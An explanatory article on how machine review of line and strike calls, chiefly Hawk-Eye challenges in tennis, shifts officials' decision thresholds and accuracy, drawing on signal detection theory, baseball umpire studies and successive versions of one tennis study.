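# How Automated Review Changes the Judgment of the People It Checks

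## What review is and how its effect on an official can be measured

In automated review, a machine checks a decision that a person has already made and reverses it if the machine's answer differs. Professional tennis adopted it in March 2006, when players at a tournament in Florida gained the right to challenge line calls. Hawk-Eye, a system that uses several cameras to reconstruct the ball's path and compute where it landed, decided the challenges. Baseball, football and cricket have since adopted their own versions, and employers can increasingly review other workers' decisions in the same way.

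A line call in the Wimbledon men's final of July 2007 shows how small the margins in these decisions can be. Roger Federer was serving at 30–30 in the fourth set when Rafael Nadal hit a deep forehand that the officials called out. Nadal challenged, and Hawk-Eye showed the ball in. *You cannot be serious!* (Collins and Evans, 2008) points out that the margin was one millimetre, while the system's makers gave its average error as 3.6 millimetres. Nadal went on to win the game. Federer said afterwards, "The umpire told me, too, he saw the ball out" (Rediff, *Federer sees red over Hawkeye*, 2007).

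That reversal changed one call, but the same officials then had to call the next close ball knowing that a player could have it reviewed too. Collins and Evans suspected that the prospect of reversal would change the call an official makes before any review. A fast ball can skid off the line in a way that looks out to any human eye, and they expected umpires to become less confident about stopping a rally based on what they saw.

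### Four ways to put a machine beside an official

*Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways baseball has used machines to help judge whether a pitch the batter let go by had crossed the strike zone, an invisible area above home plate. In 2001 the major leagues began using a camera system called QuesTec to train and grade umpires. A wrong call still stood, and the league told the umpire about it later. In trials that began in 2019, a tracking system called every pitch and the umpire received the call through an earpiece. In 2026 the major leagues settled on a challenge system, in which umpires call every pitch and players may appeal to the machine until their team has lost two appeals.

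The fourth arrangement comes from tennis. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with cameras after 148 years. The Spectator reported that the change also ended player challenges, which had been in use there since 2007.

Only the challenge system is review in the sense used here, because the official still has to decide and the machine can then overturn the decision. An official who hears the machine's answer first has to decide whether to follow it instead, and an official the machine has replaced makes no decision. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. When a machine only advises, much depends on how well people judge whether to accept its advice. Their discretion matters much less when the machine can overrule them, and embarrassment, pride and stress also affect them.

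A challenge system also limits review to the calls that players choose to challenge, so most calls go unreviewed, and the official does not know in advance which ones.

### Threshold and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explain alongside the economics of choice, separates two things that go into a close call. The official gets only an impression of where the ball landed, and the same impression can come from a ball that was in or from one that was out. Sensitivity is how well the official's impressions tell the two kinds of ball apart. The decision threshold is how sure the official must be before giving one answer rather than the other. (Psychologists call the corresponding cut-off on the scale of impressions the criterion.)

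The standard measure of sensitivity, used in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, for example, is d′ = z(H) − z(F). In tennis, H is the share of in balls that the official calls "in", F is the share of out balls that the official calls "in", and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose an official calls 85% of in balls in and 20% of out balls in, which gives a d′ of about 1.88. If the official becomes more inclined to say "in" and gets 92% of in balls right, but d′ stays the same because the official sees no better than before, the share of out balls called in must rise to about 32%. Mistaken "out" calls fall from 15 to 8 per hundred in balls, while mistaken "in" calls rise from 20 to 32 per hundred out balls. If in and out balls are equally common, the overall mistake rate rises from 17.5% to 20%. That figure alone would suggest that the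 official's eyesight was getting worse, but the change is entirely in the error composition, the way mistakes divide between the two directions.

What would make an official keener to say "in"? Write p for the official's belief that the ball was in, C_in for what a mistaken "in" costs the official, and C_out for what a mistaken "out" costs. These are personal costs: an argument with a player, a bad mark from a supervisor, the plain dislike of being wrong. An "in" call is mistaken with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_in. An "out" call has an expected cost of p × C_out. "In" is the cheaper call when

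(1 − p) × C_in < p × C_out, that is, when p > C_in / (C_in + C_out).

With equal costs the threshold is 0.5, and the official gives the likelier answer. Doubling C_out lowers the threshold to 1/3. Suppose the official thinks a ball is 40% likely to be in. If either mistake costs 1, calling the ball in costs 0.6 on average and calling it out costs 0.4, so the official calls it out. If a mistaken "out" costs 2 instead, calling the ball out costs 0.8 on average, so the official calls it in, despite having seen it equally well in both cases.

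Review changes these costs. Let u be the cost to the official of a mistake that stands, r the cost of a mistake that review reverses, and η the correction fraction, the share of initial mistakes of that kind that review finds and reverses. Each C is then (1 − η)u + ηr. If a corrected mistake feels like no mistake, r is zero and review lowers C. If a full stadium watches the correction, r may be larger than u, in which case review raises C. Almog and colleagues' model of tennis umpires allows for both possibilities. It includes a penalty for being overruled, which can cancel or outweigh the relief of seeing the right result.

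The threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalties for the two kinds of mistake, while the benefit of paying attention depends on their size. If both penalties are halved, the threshold stays the same, but the benefit of paying attention is also halved. In tennis, there is good reason to expect the ratio to change too. A mistaken "out" stops play, and a reversal cannot restart the rally, so the umpire must either replay the point or award it to the challenger, often with an unhappy player nearby. As expected, officials called more close balls in after Hawk-Eye review was introduced.

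### Baseball's count, before anyone could appeal

Officials treated identical evidence differently long before a machine could reverse their decisions. In baseball, the plate umpire calls a pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it missed. A third strike ends the batter's turn, and a fourth ball sends the batter to first base. The tally of balls and strikes is called the count, and under the rules it does not affect whether a pitch was in the zone.

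Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike*, used more than a million calls from the 2009 to 2011 seasons to compare how often umpires called a strike on pitches at the same location in different counts. The count made no difference for pitches down the middle or far outside, but it mattered a great deal at the edges of the zone. With two strikes on the batter, the chance of a called strike fell by as much as 19 percentage points in the corners. Umpires called a borderline pitch, which would otherwise be a strike half the time, a strike only 31% of the time with two strikes and 58% of the time with three balls.

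They then fitted a cost model of the same form as the one above. The average umpire had to be 64% sure of a strike to call strike three half the time, and even the least affected umpire had to be 55% sure. At 64%, the formula implies that a mistaken third strike is about 1.8 times as bad for the umpire as a mistaken ball. The original interpretation, which Stanford Graduate School of Business summarised, was that umpires in doubt avoid the call that ends the batter's turn.

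Guy Molyneux offered a good rival explanation in Baseball Prospectus in 2016, arguing that umpires are responding to where pitchers tend to throw in each count. A pitcher with two strikes on the batter has less need to throw a strike and often tries to miss the zone. Suppose a pitch looks equally like a strike and a ball. If half of all such pitches are strikes, the umpire should be 50% sure it is a strike. If only 30% of them are strikes in two-strike counts, the umpire should be only 30% sure in those counts, and "ball" is the right call even if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Because Green and Daniels computed their threshold from location alone, a change in what umpires expect would produce the same number as a change in how bad they consider each mistake.

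Green and Daniels later moved towards this view. *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green, and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires* (Gelman, 2017) quotes their conclusion that umpires combine prior beliefs with what they see "in a manner that approximates Bayes rule", the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In 2014 they had found that the two-strike effect grows when the umpire has to call at once, with a runner ready to move, but a snap judgment could reflect either reluctance to end the at-bat or a well-learned expectation about the pitch. The 19 points are therefore solid evidence that the call depended on more than location, but weaker evidence that the stakes were the reason. Anyone measuring the effect of review faces the same problem, and has to check that the mix of balls reaching the official did not change when review was introduced.

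### What each response would leave in the data

An official who knows that review is coming could respond in several ways, and could combine them.

| Response | What changes | Expected pattern in the calls |
|---|---|---|
| More care | The official looks harder and sensitivity rises | Fewer mistakes in both directions |
| Less care (the safety-net effect) | The official expects a later check to catch mistakes | More mistakes in both directions, especially where a check is likely |
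| Moved threshold | The costs of the two mistakes change by different proportions | One kind of mistake becomes rarer and the other more common |
| Deference | The official leaves the decision to the machine or the reviewer | Calls copy the machine's answer, errors included; if review comes later, calls favour whichever answer leaves the matter open |
| Skill loss | Practice without help dries up | Little sign while the machine is present; more mistakes once it is gone |

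The first three are easiest to tell apart on a graph that plots the share of balls called in against distance from the line. The curve is low for balls well out, high for balls well in, and climbs steeply near the line. A moved threshold shifts the whole curve sideways. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* describes this shift in monkeys rewarded more for one answer than for the other. A change in sensitivity makes the climb steeper or shallower. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two measurements for baseball: where umpires switch from "ball" to "strike" at each edge of the zone, and how sharply they switch.

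When an official starts making more of one kind of mistake and fewer of the other, the shift alone doesn't reveal its cause. The official may be trying to avoid embarrassing reversals, or may have learned from them. A line judge who learns from the screen that fast balls land shorter than they look will call more of them in, even if the consequences of each mistake stay the same. Deference is harder to detect. If the official hears the machine's answer before deciding, an accurate machine and an attentive official will agree nearly all the time, so only the machine's errors can show whether the official is deferring to it. Measuring skill loss requires a period in which the official works without the machine.

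### Why sport, and what a fair comparison needs

Most work is much harder to study than line calling, because the right answer is unknown for many of the decisions. Bail is the standard example. The court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial or commit another offence only if the judge releases that defendant. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

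Suppose a judge who used to detain 30 of every 100 defendants comes under review and starts detaining 40, and fewer of the released defendants get into trouble. The judge may have become better at telling risky people from safe ones, or may just have become stricter. To tell which, a researcher would have to count the safe people the judge detained, and no such count exists. Judges may also know things about a defendant that aren't in the file, so a decision that looks like a mistake may not be one.

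All the counts exist for tennis. Hawk-Eye logs where each ball bounced whether or not a player challenges, and the line judge has no obvious private information. Challenged calls alone would overstate the mistake rate, because players challenge the calls they think are wrong. By August 2007, Hawk-Eye had reversed 859 of the 2,262 calls challenged on the men's tour, or 38%. The New York Sun's *Despite Doubters, Hawk-Eye Proves Its Worth* (2007) remarked that baseball would be in uproar if its umpires got 40% of balls and strikes wrong. Across all calls on balls landing within ten centimetres of the line, challenged or not, Almog and colleagues put the initial mistake rate at about 12% with review in place.

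Hawk-Eye's recorded answer can also be wrong. Collins and Evans calculated that if its errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 3.6 millimetres implies a miss of more than 9 millimetres about one time in twenty. Hawk-Eye will therefore mislabel some balls that land within a few millimetres of the line. These mistakes make the measurements less accurate, but they cannot by themselves produce a difference between matches with and without review, as long as the system is equally accurate in both.

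Errors are harder to measure in baseball because people disagree about which calls are correct. The rulebook's strike zone is a three-dimensional box that depends on the batter's stance, whereas the machine's zone is a flat rectangle that depends on the batter's height. A curveball that just clips the front of the box is a strike under the rulebook, but Wang and colleagues report that umpires typically call it a ball. An umpire's measured error rate therefore depends on which zone the researcher uses.

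Even with reliable answers for every call, researchers have to estimate what the official would have done without review. No tennis tour assigned review to matches at random, so they rely on a natural experiment, a change that reaches some matches and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. They need the initial call as well as the final one, because the score may show only the corrected result after a successful challenge. They also need ball-tracking data from before review began. Tennis has such data because Hawk-Eye had a test period in which it served broadcasters and recorded data, but players could not challenge calls.

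As the last requirement, Almog and colleagues assume only that no other change at the time, in the mix of tournaments, the difficulty of the shots or the officiating, would by itself have pushed close calls towards "in". Nobody can test this directly, because nearly all the tournaments without review took place before those with it. Clay-court events did not adopt Hawk-Eye, but they are a poor comparison group. The ball leaves a mark on clay and players could ask the umpire to inspect it, so those officials were already working under a kind of review.

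A before-and-after comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the threat of reversal. Television viewers could already see Hawk-Eye's results before players were allowed to challenge calls. With review, the result also appeared on a screen in front of the official and the crowd and could change the score. The comparison measures the combined effect of these changes.

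## Tennis line calls after Hawk-Eye review

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) finds that tennis officials began calling more close balls in after 2006. They were then wrong more often on balls that landed just outside the line and apparently less often on balls that landed just inside it, while their overall accuracy changed little. The paper is the November 2026 version of a study that first appeared in 2024. The 2024 version reported simply that officials became more accurate once a machine could overrule them, and it also estimated how much they disliked being overruled.

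### What followed a successful challenge

Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) links the adoption of review to the 2004 US Open, where several disputed calls went against Serena Williams in the final set of a match she lost to Jennifer Capriati. Under the rules adopted two years later, each player had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if Hawk-Eye upheld the call. Players very rarely ran out, so officials could nearly always be challenged. A crew of up to ten officials made the initial calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's result. The crew usually included nine line judges, each watching particular lines, and a chair umpire who could overrule them. When a player challenged a call, a large screen showed the whole stadium the ball's path and where it landed.

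When review changed a call from in to out, the challenger usually won the point because the opponent's shot had missed. On a first serve, however, the reversal only produced a fault, and the server normally went on to a second serve.

When review reversed an "out" call, the chair umpire had to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball if nobody had called it out. Cameras could not show this. If the umpire decided the opponent could not have returned the ball, the player who hit it won the point. Otherwise, the players replayed the point.

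Suppose a player has pulled the opponent wide and hits the sideline just as a line judge shouts "out". When review reverses the call, the hitter will insist that the opponent could not have reached the ball, and the opponent will insist that they stopped running only because of the shout. Whichever way the chair umpire rules, one of them will feel wronged, and a replay erases the advantage the hitter had built in the rally.

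A mistaken "out" could therefore embarrass the officials twice, when the replay showed the error and again during the argument over the point. In the cost model from the previous section, this raises C_out relative to C_in and lowers the threshold for calling a ball in.

Versions of this protocol are still in use. Tennis Canada's *Review Electronic Line Calling Procedures for Players* (2026) allows competitors at the outdoor junior nationals unlimited reviews, and the original call stands if the review is inconclusive.

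### Rebuilding the initial calls

Nobody recorded the officials' call on each ball, so Almog and colleagues inferred the calls from two datasets. The first was Hawk-Eye's own records of 1.8 million bounces in more than 1,800 men's singles matches between March 2005 and March 2009. These records give the position of each bounce, the score and the winner of the point, but not whether the result followed from the officials' call or from a successful challenge. The second dataset, which Ran Abramitzky and colleagues had compiled from umpires' match sheets, lists the challenges at tournaments from 2006 to 2008. Of the 2,108 challenges at tournaments covered by both datasets, Almog and colleagues matched 2,038 to a particular ball.

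The sample excludes clay courts and contains 698 matches from 35 tournament editions, an edition being one year's staging of an event. Seven editions, with 109 matches, had no Hawk-Eye review. Six of these were in 2005, and the seventh was the June 2006 tournament at Queen's Club in London. The other 28 editions, with 589 matches, had review.

Where a challenge had succeeded, they restored the call that it had reversed. For all other balls, they inferred mistakes from what happened next, using four rules:

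- If a ball landed out and the player who hit it still won the point, the officials had wrongly called it in.
- They had made the same mistake if a ball landed out and at least three more strokes followed.
- If every stroke in a rally landed in and the player who hit last lost the point, the officials had wrongly called that last ball out.
- If a first serve landed in and a second serve followed, they had wrongly called the first serve out. This rule also picks up points that the players had to replay.

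The second rule needs three strokes because players often hit the ball once or twice more after an "out" call. When Almog and colleagues tried the rule with two strokes, only about half of the balls it picked out were real mistakes.

The researchers checked the rules against full video of 43 matches and confirmed 137 of the 148 mistakes the rules had flagged. The fourth rule was the least accurate, with 36 of its 43 flags correct, partly because a serve that clips the net is also followed by another serve. They stopped using it for balls more than 40 mm from the line because it did so badly there.

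All 43 matches in the audit come from tournaments with challenge records, so the rules were never tested on a match without review. Net-clipping serves and similar oddities should be equally common in both periods, and it's hard to see why the rules would fail in opposite directions on the two sides of the line. The unmatched challenges matter a little more. If one of them succeeded, the records show only the corrected call, so the data probably omit one or two of the officials' mistakes per thousand close calls in the period with review.

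Almog and colleagues treat Hawk-Eye's readings as correct for both periods, as the men's tour does. The system's average error is 3.6 mm, on a ball 67 mm wide, so it would put about 9% of the balls that land within 20 mm of the line on the wrong side. Hawk-Eye may have improved between 2005 and 2008, but better measurement would reduce the recorded mistakes on both sides of the line, so it could not cause an increase on one side.

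### More "in" calls near the line

The main analysis divides the 100 mm on either side of the line into ten strips, each 20 mm wide. For every ball in these strips, it estimates the chance of a mistaken initial call as

baseline for strip b + α_b × review + adjustments for the shot and match,

where "review" is 1 if the tournament had review and 0 if it didn't. Each α_b is the change in the mistake rate for one strip. The adjustments cover the speed of the ball, the score, the round and the tier of the tournament. A single average across the strips could hide a moved threshold.

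Without review, officials wrongly called about 25% of balls "in" when they landed in the strip just outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. In the strip just inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower with review. The drop seems to have been larger in the next strip inward, since the average drop across the two inside strips was about 5.9 points, which implies nearly 8 in the second. Of all balls that landed within 20 mm of the line on either side, officials called 42.8% "in" without review and 49.0% with it.

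Balls this close make up only 0.7% of all bounces, or fewer than five per match, so the rise in errors just outside the line amounts to roughly one extra mistaken "in" call every five matches. The estimate of how officials called balls without review is based on about 560 such balls from both sides of the line.

The raw counts for all balls within 100 mm allow a rough check of sensitivity and threshold, the two measures from signal detection theory. Without review, officials called in 84.9% of the balls that were in and 12.4% of those that were out. With review, they called in 88.2% and 13.2%. Sensitivity, measured by d′, rises from about 2.19 to 2.30. If every call were independent, that rise would be about 1.7 times its standard error (a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance) and so could easily be luck, while the change in threshold would be nearly three times its standard error.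 Calls within a tournament are not independent, and these counts mix easy balls with hard ones, but the results are consistent with the main analysis, which also found a clearer change in threshold than in sensitivity.

Officials seem to have adapted to review gradually. Almog and colleagues fitted linear trends to the share of balls within 20 mm of the line that officials called in. This share fell by 0.62 percentage points a month before review was introduced and rose by 0.61 a month afterwards. The earlier decline is harder to believe, since it would mean a drop of about nine percentage points between March 2005 and June 2006 for no known reason. It more likely reflects differences between the few tournaments in that period.

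The shift also looks larger in the early rounds of tournaments than from the quarter-finals on, where no strip shows a statistically significant change. Officials earn places in the later rounds by performing well, so the better ones may have been less affected. Almog and colleagues mention a similar pattern that David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu found among radiologists in 2022. The less skilled ones more strongly favoured the less serious mistake, diagnosing pneumonia in healthy patients. In tennis this explanation remains a guess, because the data do not identify officials, the difference between early and late rounds could be chance, and a comparison of top-tier with lower-tier tournaments showed nothing similar.

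### Did officials take less care?

For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the estimated mistake rate in officials' initial calls fell by 1.1 percentage points, about 8% of its earlier level, with a standard error of 0.8. The fall is not statistically significant, so officials may not have improved at all. But a safety-net effect should have made initial calls less accurate overall. The estimate is evidence against a large effect of this kind, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2.7 percentage points to a rise of about 0.5.

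That average combines different results for serves and other shots. The table gives the estimated change in the mistake rate with review, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Distance from the line | Serves | Other shots |
|---|---|---|
| Within 100 mm | 0.0 (0.9), from 13.7% | −2.3 (1.2), from 13.6% |
| 20 to 100 mm | −1.7 (0.9), from 9.1% | −2.0 (0.9), from 8.0% |
| Within 20 mm | +7.3 (2.1), from 31.9% | −3.1 (3.2), from 32.5% |

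Officials made fewer mistakes on moderately close balls of both kinds but many more on the closest serves. The rise of 7.3 percentage points remains statistically significant when Almog and colleagues calculate the standard error by match instead of by tournament, which increases the standard error to 3.0.

Serves average 150 km/h and other shots 83 km/h, but officials know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land, which seems to help a great deal. Without review, officials made mistakes on 11.6% of the slowest quarter of serves that landed within 100 mm of the line, and on 15.6% of the fastest quarter of other shots, even though those serves were faster on average.

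In Kellogg Insight, the researchers suggest that officials were already concentrating as hard as they could on serves, so review mainly changed which way they called doubtful balls. On their account, officials could pay more attention during rallies, when a close ball can land at any time and near any line, and the extra attention helped more because the ball was slower. This explanation fits the estimates but has not been tested directly. The gap of 10.4 percentage points between the closest serves and the closest other shots is large compared with its uncertainty. It is about 2.7 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, which they may not be, because both come from the same tournaments.

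Another result gives some support to the idea that officials took more care. The raw mistake rate was lower with review in eight of the ten strips. Five of the ten lie outside the line, so mistaken "in" calls must have become rarer in at least three of those five. If officials had only become more willing to call balls "in", such mistakes would have become more common in all five. The pattern would make sense if officials also got somewhat better at judging easier balls, although Almog and colleagues warn that mistake rates do not measure effort.

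### How officials responded to a reversal

The comparison between tournaments can't show how officials reacted to particular corrections, so Almog and colleagues tested whether calls on balls within 20 mm of the line changed as reversals accumulated in matches with review. They compared calls only with others from the same match, so differences between crews or courts could not have caused the result.

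After a challenge reversed a call from "in" to "out", officials became less likely to call later close balls in, and after the opposite reversal they became more likely to. The second effect was larger by 10.3 percentage points per reversal, a difference that would arise by chance about 1% of the time. In a more flexible analysis, the differences after one, two, and three or more reversals were 12.5, 17.8 and 15.6 percentage points, but taken together these estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance (p = 0.151).

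Failed challenges provide a comparison because they also involve an unhappy player and a wait for the screen. After a reversed "out" call, officials shifted towards "in" by 11.5 percentage points more than after an "out" call that Hawk-Eye upheld (p = 0.004). After a reversed "in" call, they shifted towards "out" by 6.7 percentage points more than after an upheld "in" call (p = 0.078). Being corrected seems to have affected officials' calls beyond any effect of being challenged.

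Some of the apparent response could still arise without any change in the officials. Suppose a match has five very close balls and the officials wrongly call the second one out. The calls up to the reversal must include that "out", while each of the remaining three could be "in" or "out". If the officials carry on as before, the later calls will on average contain a larger share of "ins" than the earlier ones. After a mistaken "in" call, the later calls will on average contain a larger share of "outs". Comparing a match only with itself makes this problem worse when the match has so few close balls.

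Comparing reversals with failed challenges removes some of this distortion, because an upheld "out" also follows an "out" call. It may not remove all of it, because a mistaken call departs further than a correct one from what the ball's position would predict. The distortion affects both kinds of reversal, so it is harder to use it to explain the stronger response to mistaken "out" calls. That stronger response is also the finding most relevant to the remedy. But players choose when to challenge, and Almog and colleagues treat the whole analysis as suggestive.

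### Was review the cause?

Nearly all the matches without review were played before those with it, so anything else that changed between 2005 and 2008 could have affected the calls. For example, the group of officials may have changed, which we can't rule out because the data don't include who officiated.

A leading official who had helped to test and introduce Hawk-Eye told Almog and colleagues that there were no substantial changes to the pool of umpires, their training or the positioning of line judges, and that nobody told umpires to call more balls in. This is useful testimony about the most likely alternative explanations, though it comes from one person recalling events from many years earlier.

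The balls' speeds and distances from the line were similar in both periods, and adjusting for the shot and the match changed the main estimate only from 8.5 to 8.6 percentage points. The shift towards "in" also appears in each half of the review period.

It is harder to tell how much chance could have contributed to the result. The study has nearly 17,000 balls within 100 mm of the line, but calls at the same tournament share a court, a set of cameras and many of the same officials. Statistically, the study is therefore closer to a comparison of seven tournaments with 28 others than to one of thousands of independent calls. Almog and colleagues allow for this with a wild cluster bootstrap. They assume that review has no effect, take the variation left unexplained under that assumption, and randomly flip its sign for whole tournaments at a time. Repeating this many times shows how often a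 result as large as the real one would appear by chance.

The test compares the change in mistakes in the strip just outside the line with the average change in the two strips just inside it. The change outside is 14.5 percentage points higher, and chance would produce a difference that large about 3.4% of the time (p = 0.034). Taken alone, the fall of 4.1 percentage points just inside the line is much less certain (p = 0.256).

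A stricter comparison uses only the six events played both with and without review (Indian Wells, Miami, Queen's Club, Montreal, Cincinnati and the year-end tournament in Shanghai) and compares each event with itself. The difference across the line falls to 10.2 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.152. Leaving out one event at a time gives estimates between 7.7 and 12.5 points, so no single tournament accounts for the result. Shanghai is an imperfect match because it switched from carpet to a hard court between 2005 and 2006.

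The estimate may have dropped from 14.5 to 10.2 because differences between tournaments inflated the first figure, or because estimates from a smaller sample are less stable. Both estimates are in the direction expected from the remedy, as are the serve and within-match results. The evidence therefore best supports a shift towards "in", but the size of the shift is uncertain.

Television replays already exposed bad calls in the matches before Hawk-Eye review, so the baseline would already include any extra care officials took because they were on television. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of introducing cameras to a job that nobody has watched before.

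### Why would officials favour "in"?

Within 100 mm of the line, review reversed 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls. Officials who only wanted fewer reversals should therefore have leaned towards "out", but they shifted towards "in". If fear of reversal caused that shift, they must have minded reversed "out" calls more, plausibly because of the dispute over the remedy.

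Formal penalties are a less likely reason. For the first couple of years, the authorities did not use Hawk-Eye's results to grade umpires, so a reversal had no automatic effect on an official's certification. The discomfort came from being overruled on a screen in front of the players and the crowd.

Officials may also have learned from the screen that balls that land in often look out. Before review, they called "in" on fewer than half of the balls within 20 mm of the line. Almog and colleagues connect this with research by David Whitney and others on how professional tennis referees misjudge the position of bouncing balls. The gradual rise after 2006 fits this explanation well, but the rise in mistakes on close serves fits less well, since correcting a bias should reduce mistakes.

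A form of deference could produce the same pattern. On clay, officials could call a doubtful ball in, which let the rally continue, and wait for the receiving player to ask for an inspection of the mark. Hawk-Eye gave officials on other surfaces a similar option. Almog and colleagues found that players challenged the two kinds of close mistake at similar rates, but the calls alone don't show whether officials said "in" because they believed it or because they wanted to leave the decision to the players.

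### The 2024 version and its model of attention

The central explanation in the 2024 version, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, is rational inattention, an economic theory in which people decide how closely to look by weighing the consequences of mistakes against the effort of paying attention. The theory can explain both more accurate calls and a shifted threshold.

In the standard form of the theory, an official begins with a general idea of how often close balls are in and then chooses how much information to take from each ball. Information means a reduction in uncertainty, which the theory measures with Claude Shannon's formula for entropy, and each unit of it costs the official κ in effort. The official settles on the pattern of calls that minimises

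expected cost of mistakes + κ × information.

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015 what the best pattern looks like. Let λ be the share of all balls that the official calls in. When a ball is really in, the chance that the official calls it out is

(1 − λ)e^(−C_out/κ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)e^(−C_out/κ)].

The chance shrinks as a mistaken "out" becomes more costly or attention becomes cheaper. A matching formula with C_in applies to balls that are out. Together they allow a researcher to work backwards from the calls to the costs. If p is the share of "in" calls on which the ball really was in, and q is the share of "out" calls on which the ball was in as well, then

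C_out/κ = ln(p/q) and C_in/κ = ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

The counts in the November 2026 version can illustrate how this works, although Almog and colleagues no longer make the calculation. Within 100 mm of the line, p is 89.2% and q is 17.2% without review, and p is 88.3% and q is 13.4% with it. In units of κ, the penalty for a mistaken "out" rises 15% with review, from 1.64 to 1.89, while the penalty for a mistaken "in" barely changes, from 2.04 to 2.01.

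The previous section gave the cost of a mistake under review as (1 − η)u + ηr, where u is the cost of a mistake that stands and r is the cost of one that review reverses. If κ and u stayed the same after 2006, r is the only unknown. For mistaken "out" calls, with η at 0.216, r is about 2.77, or 1.7 times the cost of a mistake that stands. For mistaken "in" calls, it is about 0.95 times that cost. On these figures, officials disliked having a mistaken "out" call reversed more than having it stand, even though the reversal produced the right line call.

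These estimates are reliable only if officials changed their calls entirely because some mistakes had become more painful to them than others. If officials had instead learned from the screen to call more balls in, the formula would still give a higher value for the pain of a mistaken "out" call. The same problem arises with baseball's two-strike counts.

An earlier version of the tennis paper assumed that, before review, officials minded both kinds of mistake equally. But the formula, applied to calls from that period, implies that they minded a mistaken "out" only about 0.8 times as much as a mistaken "in". Officials may really have preferred mistaken "out" calls, for some unknown reason. Or the balls may have looked out to them, in which case the model treats a feature of human vision as a preference.

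The November 2026 version leaves out the model. It keeps most of the estimates that Kellogg Insight reported from the 2024 version but draws more limited conclusions from them.

| Claim | 2024 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Officials call more close balls in | "In" calls up 12.6% within 20 mm | Kept: from 42.8% to 49.0%, a rise of about 14% |
| Mistakes on close serves increase | Up 22.9% | Kept: the same 22.9%, or 7.3 percentage points |
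| Officials become more accurate overall | Mistake rate down 8%, presented as a main finding | Weakened: still down 8%, but not statistically significant |
| Officials avoid mistaken "out" calls because reversals are awkward and embarrassing | The researchers' main explanation | Weakened: one of several explanations that the data cannot separate |
| Being overruled has a psychological cost of a certain size | Estimated with the attention model | Dropped |
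| The effect comes from oversight by AI | Built into the title and the argument | Dropped: the response may be to review of any kind |

The change in the third row is the most important, because the claim that AI oversight makes people more accurate spread furthest beyond tennis. Kellogg Insight put it in the subheading of its article, qualified by "in many cases". The later version claims only that there is no evidence of officials becoming less accurate. This result still matters to anyone worried about a safety-net effect, but it gives no good reason to expect people to make better initial decisions when a machine reviews them.

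In 2024, Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, distinguished between final decisions, which he told Kellogg Insight were "way better," and the umpires' own performance, which was the subject of the study. That distinction still holds after all these revisions. The new version replaces the attention model with a calculation of when better final decisions are worth the cost of review, given that officials have changed the calls they make.

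## What review is worth once people respond to it

A tournament deciding whether to pay for review could estimate its value by counting the mistakes its officials already make and working out how many the machine would reverse. That calculation assumes the officials will go on making the same mistakes. Almog and colleagues compare it with one based on the mistakes officials made once players could challenge their calls. Either calculation can give the higher value, and sometimes the system is worth buying under only one of them.

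### Two estimates of the benefit

Take one kind of mistake, such as calling an out ball in. Let E₀ be the share of all calls on which officials make this mistake without review, and E₁ the share with review. As before, η is the correction fraction.

A mistake that stands causes the organisation a loss of w. A mistake that review reverses still causes a loss of k from the remedy, such as replaying a point in tennis. Both include losses to society if the organisation counts wider harms, and both are separate from the losses the official bears personally.

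Without review, this kind of mistake costs E₀w per call on average. With review, each initial mistake costs an average of

ℓ = (1 − η)w + ηk.

If officials carry on as before, the cost per call falls from E₀w to E₀ℓ. Adding up both kinds of mistake gives the fixed-decision estimate of the benefit:

B_fixed = sum of E₀(w − ℓ) = sum of ηE₀(w − k).

The response estimate replaces the old mistakes with the ones officials make under review:

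B_resp = sum of (E₀w − E₁ℓ).

Review is worth buying if the benefit is larger than H, the cost per call of running it. Subtracting the first estimate from the second leaves

B_resp − B_fixed = sum of (E₀ − E₁)ℓ.

Each mistake that officials stop making therefore adds ℓ to the value of review, and each new mistake subtracts ℓ. The amount is ℓ rather than w because review would have caught some of those mistakes anyway.

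### The tennis numbers

For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, review reversed 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls and 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. The table applies those percentages to the mistakes officials made with and without review.

| Per 100 close calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial mistakes without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.88 |
| Fixed-decision estimate: reversed | 1.89 | 1.79 | 3.68 |
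| Fixed-decision estimate: left standing | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |
| Initial mistakes with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.47 |
| Response estimate: reversed | 2.09 | 1.35 | 3.45 |
| Response estimate: left standing | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

The fixed-decision estimate is that review removes 3.68 mistakes per 100 close calls. The response estimate is 4.86, a drop from 13.88 to 9.02. If every mistake costs the same and remedies cost nothing, a tournament could justify spending about 32% more on review than it could under the fixed-decision estimate.

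When the estimate accounts for how officials respond to review, the machine reverses slightly fewer calls, even though more mistakes disappear. A tournament that judged the system by its reversals would not count the mistakes that officials stopped making.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues used randomly selected audits to measure how much more tax people paid in the years after an audit. The extra tax came to at least three times the revenue from the audit itself.

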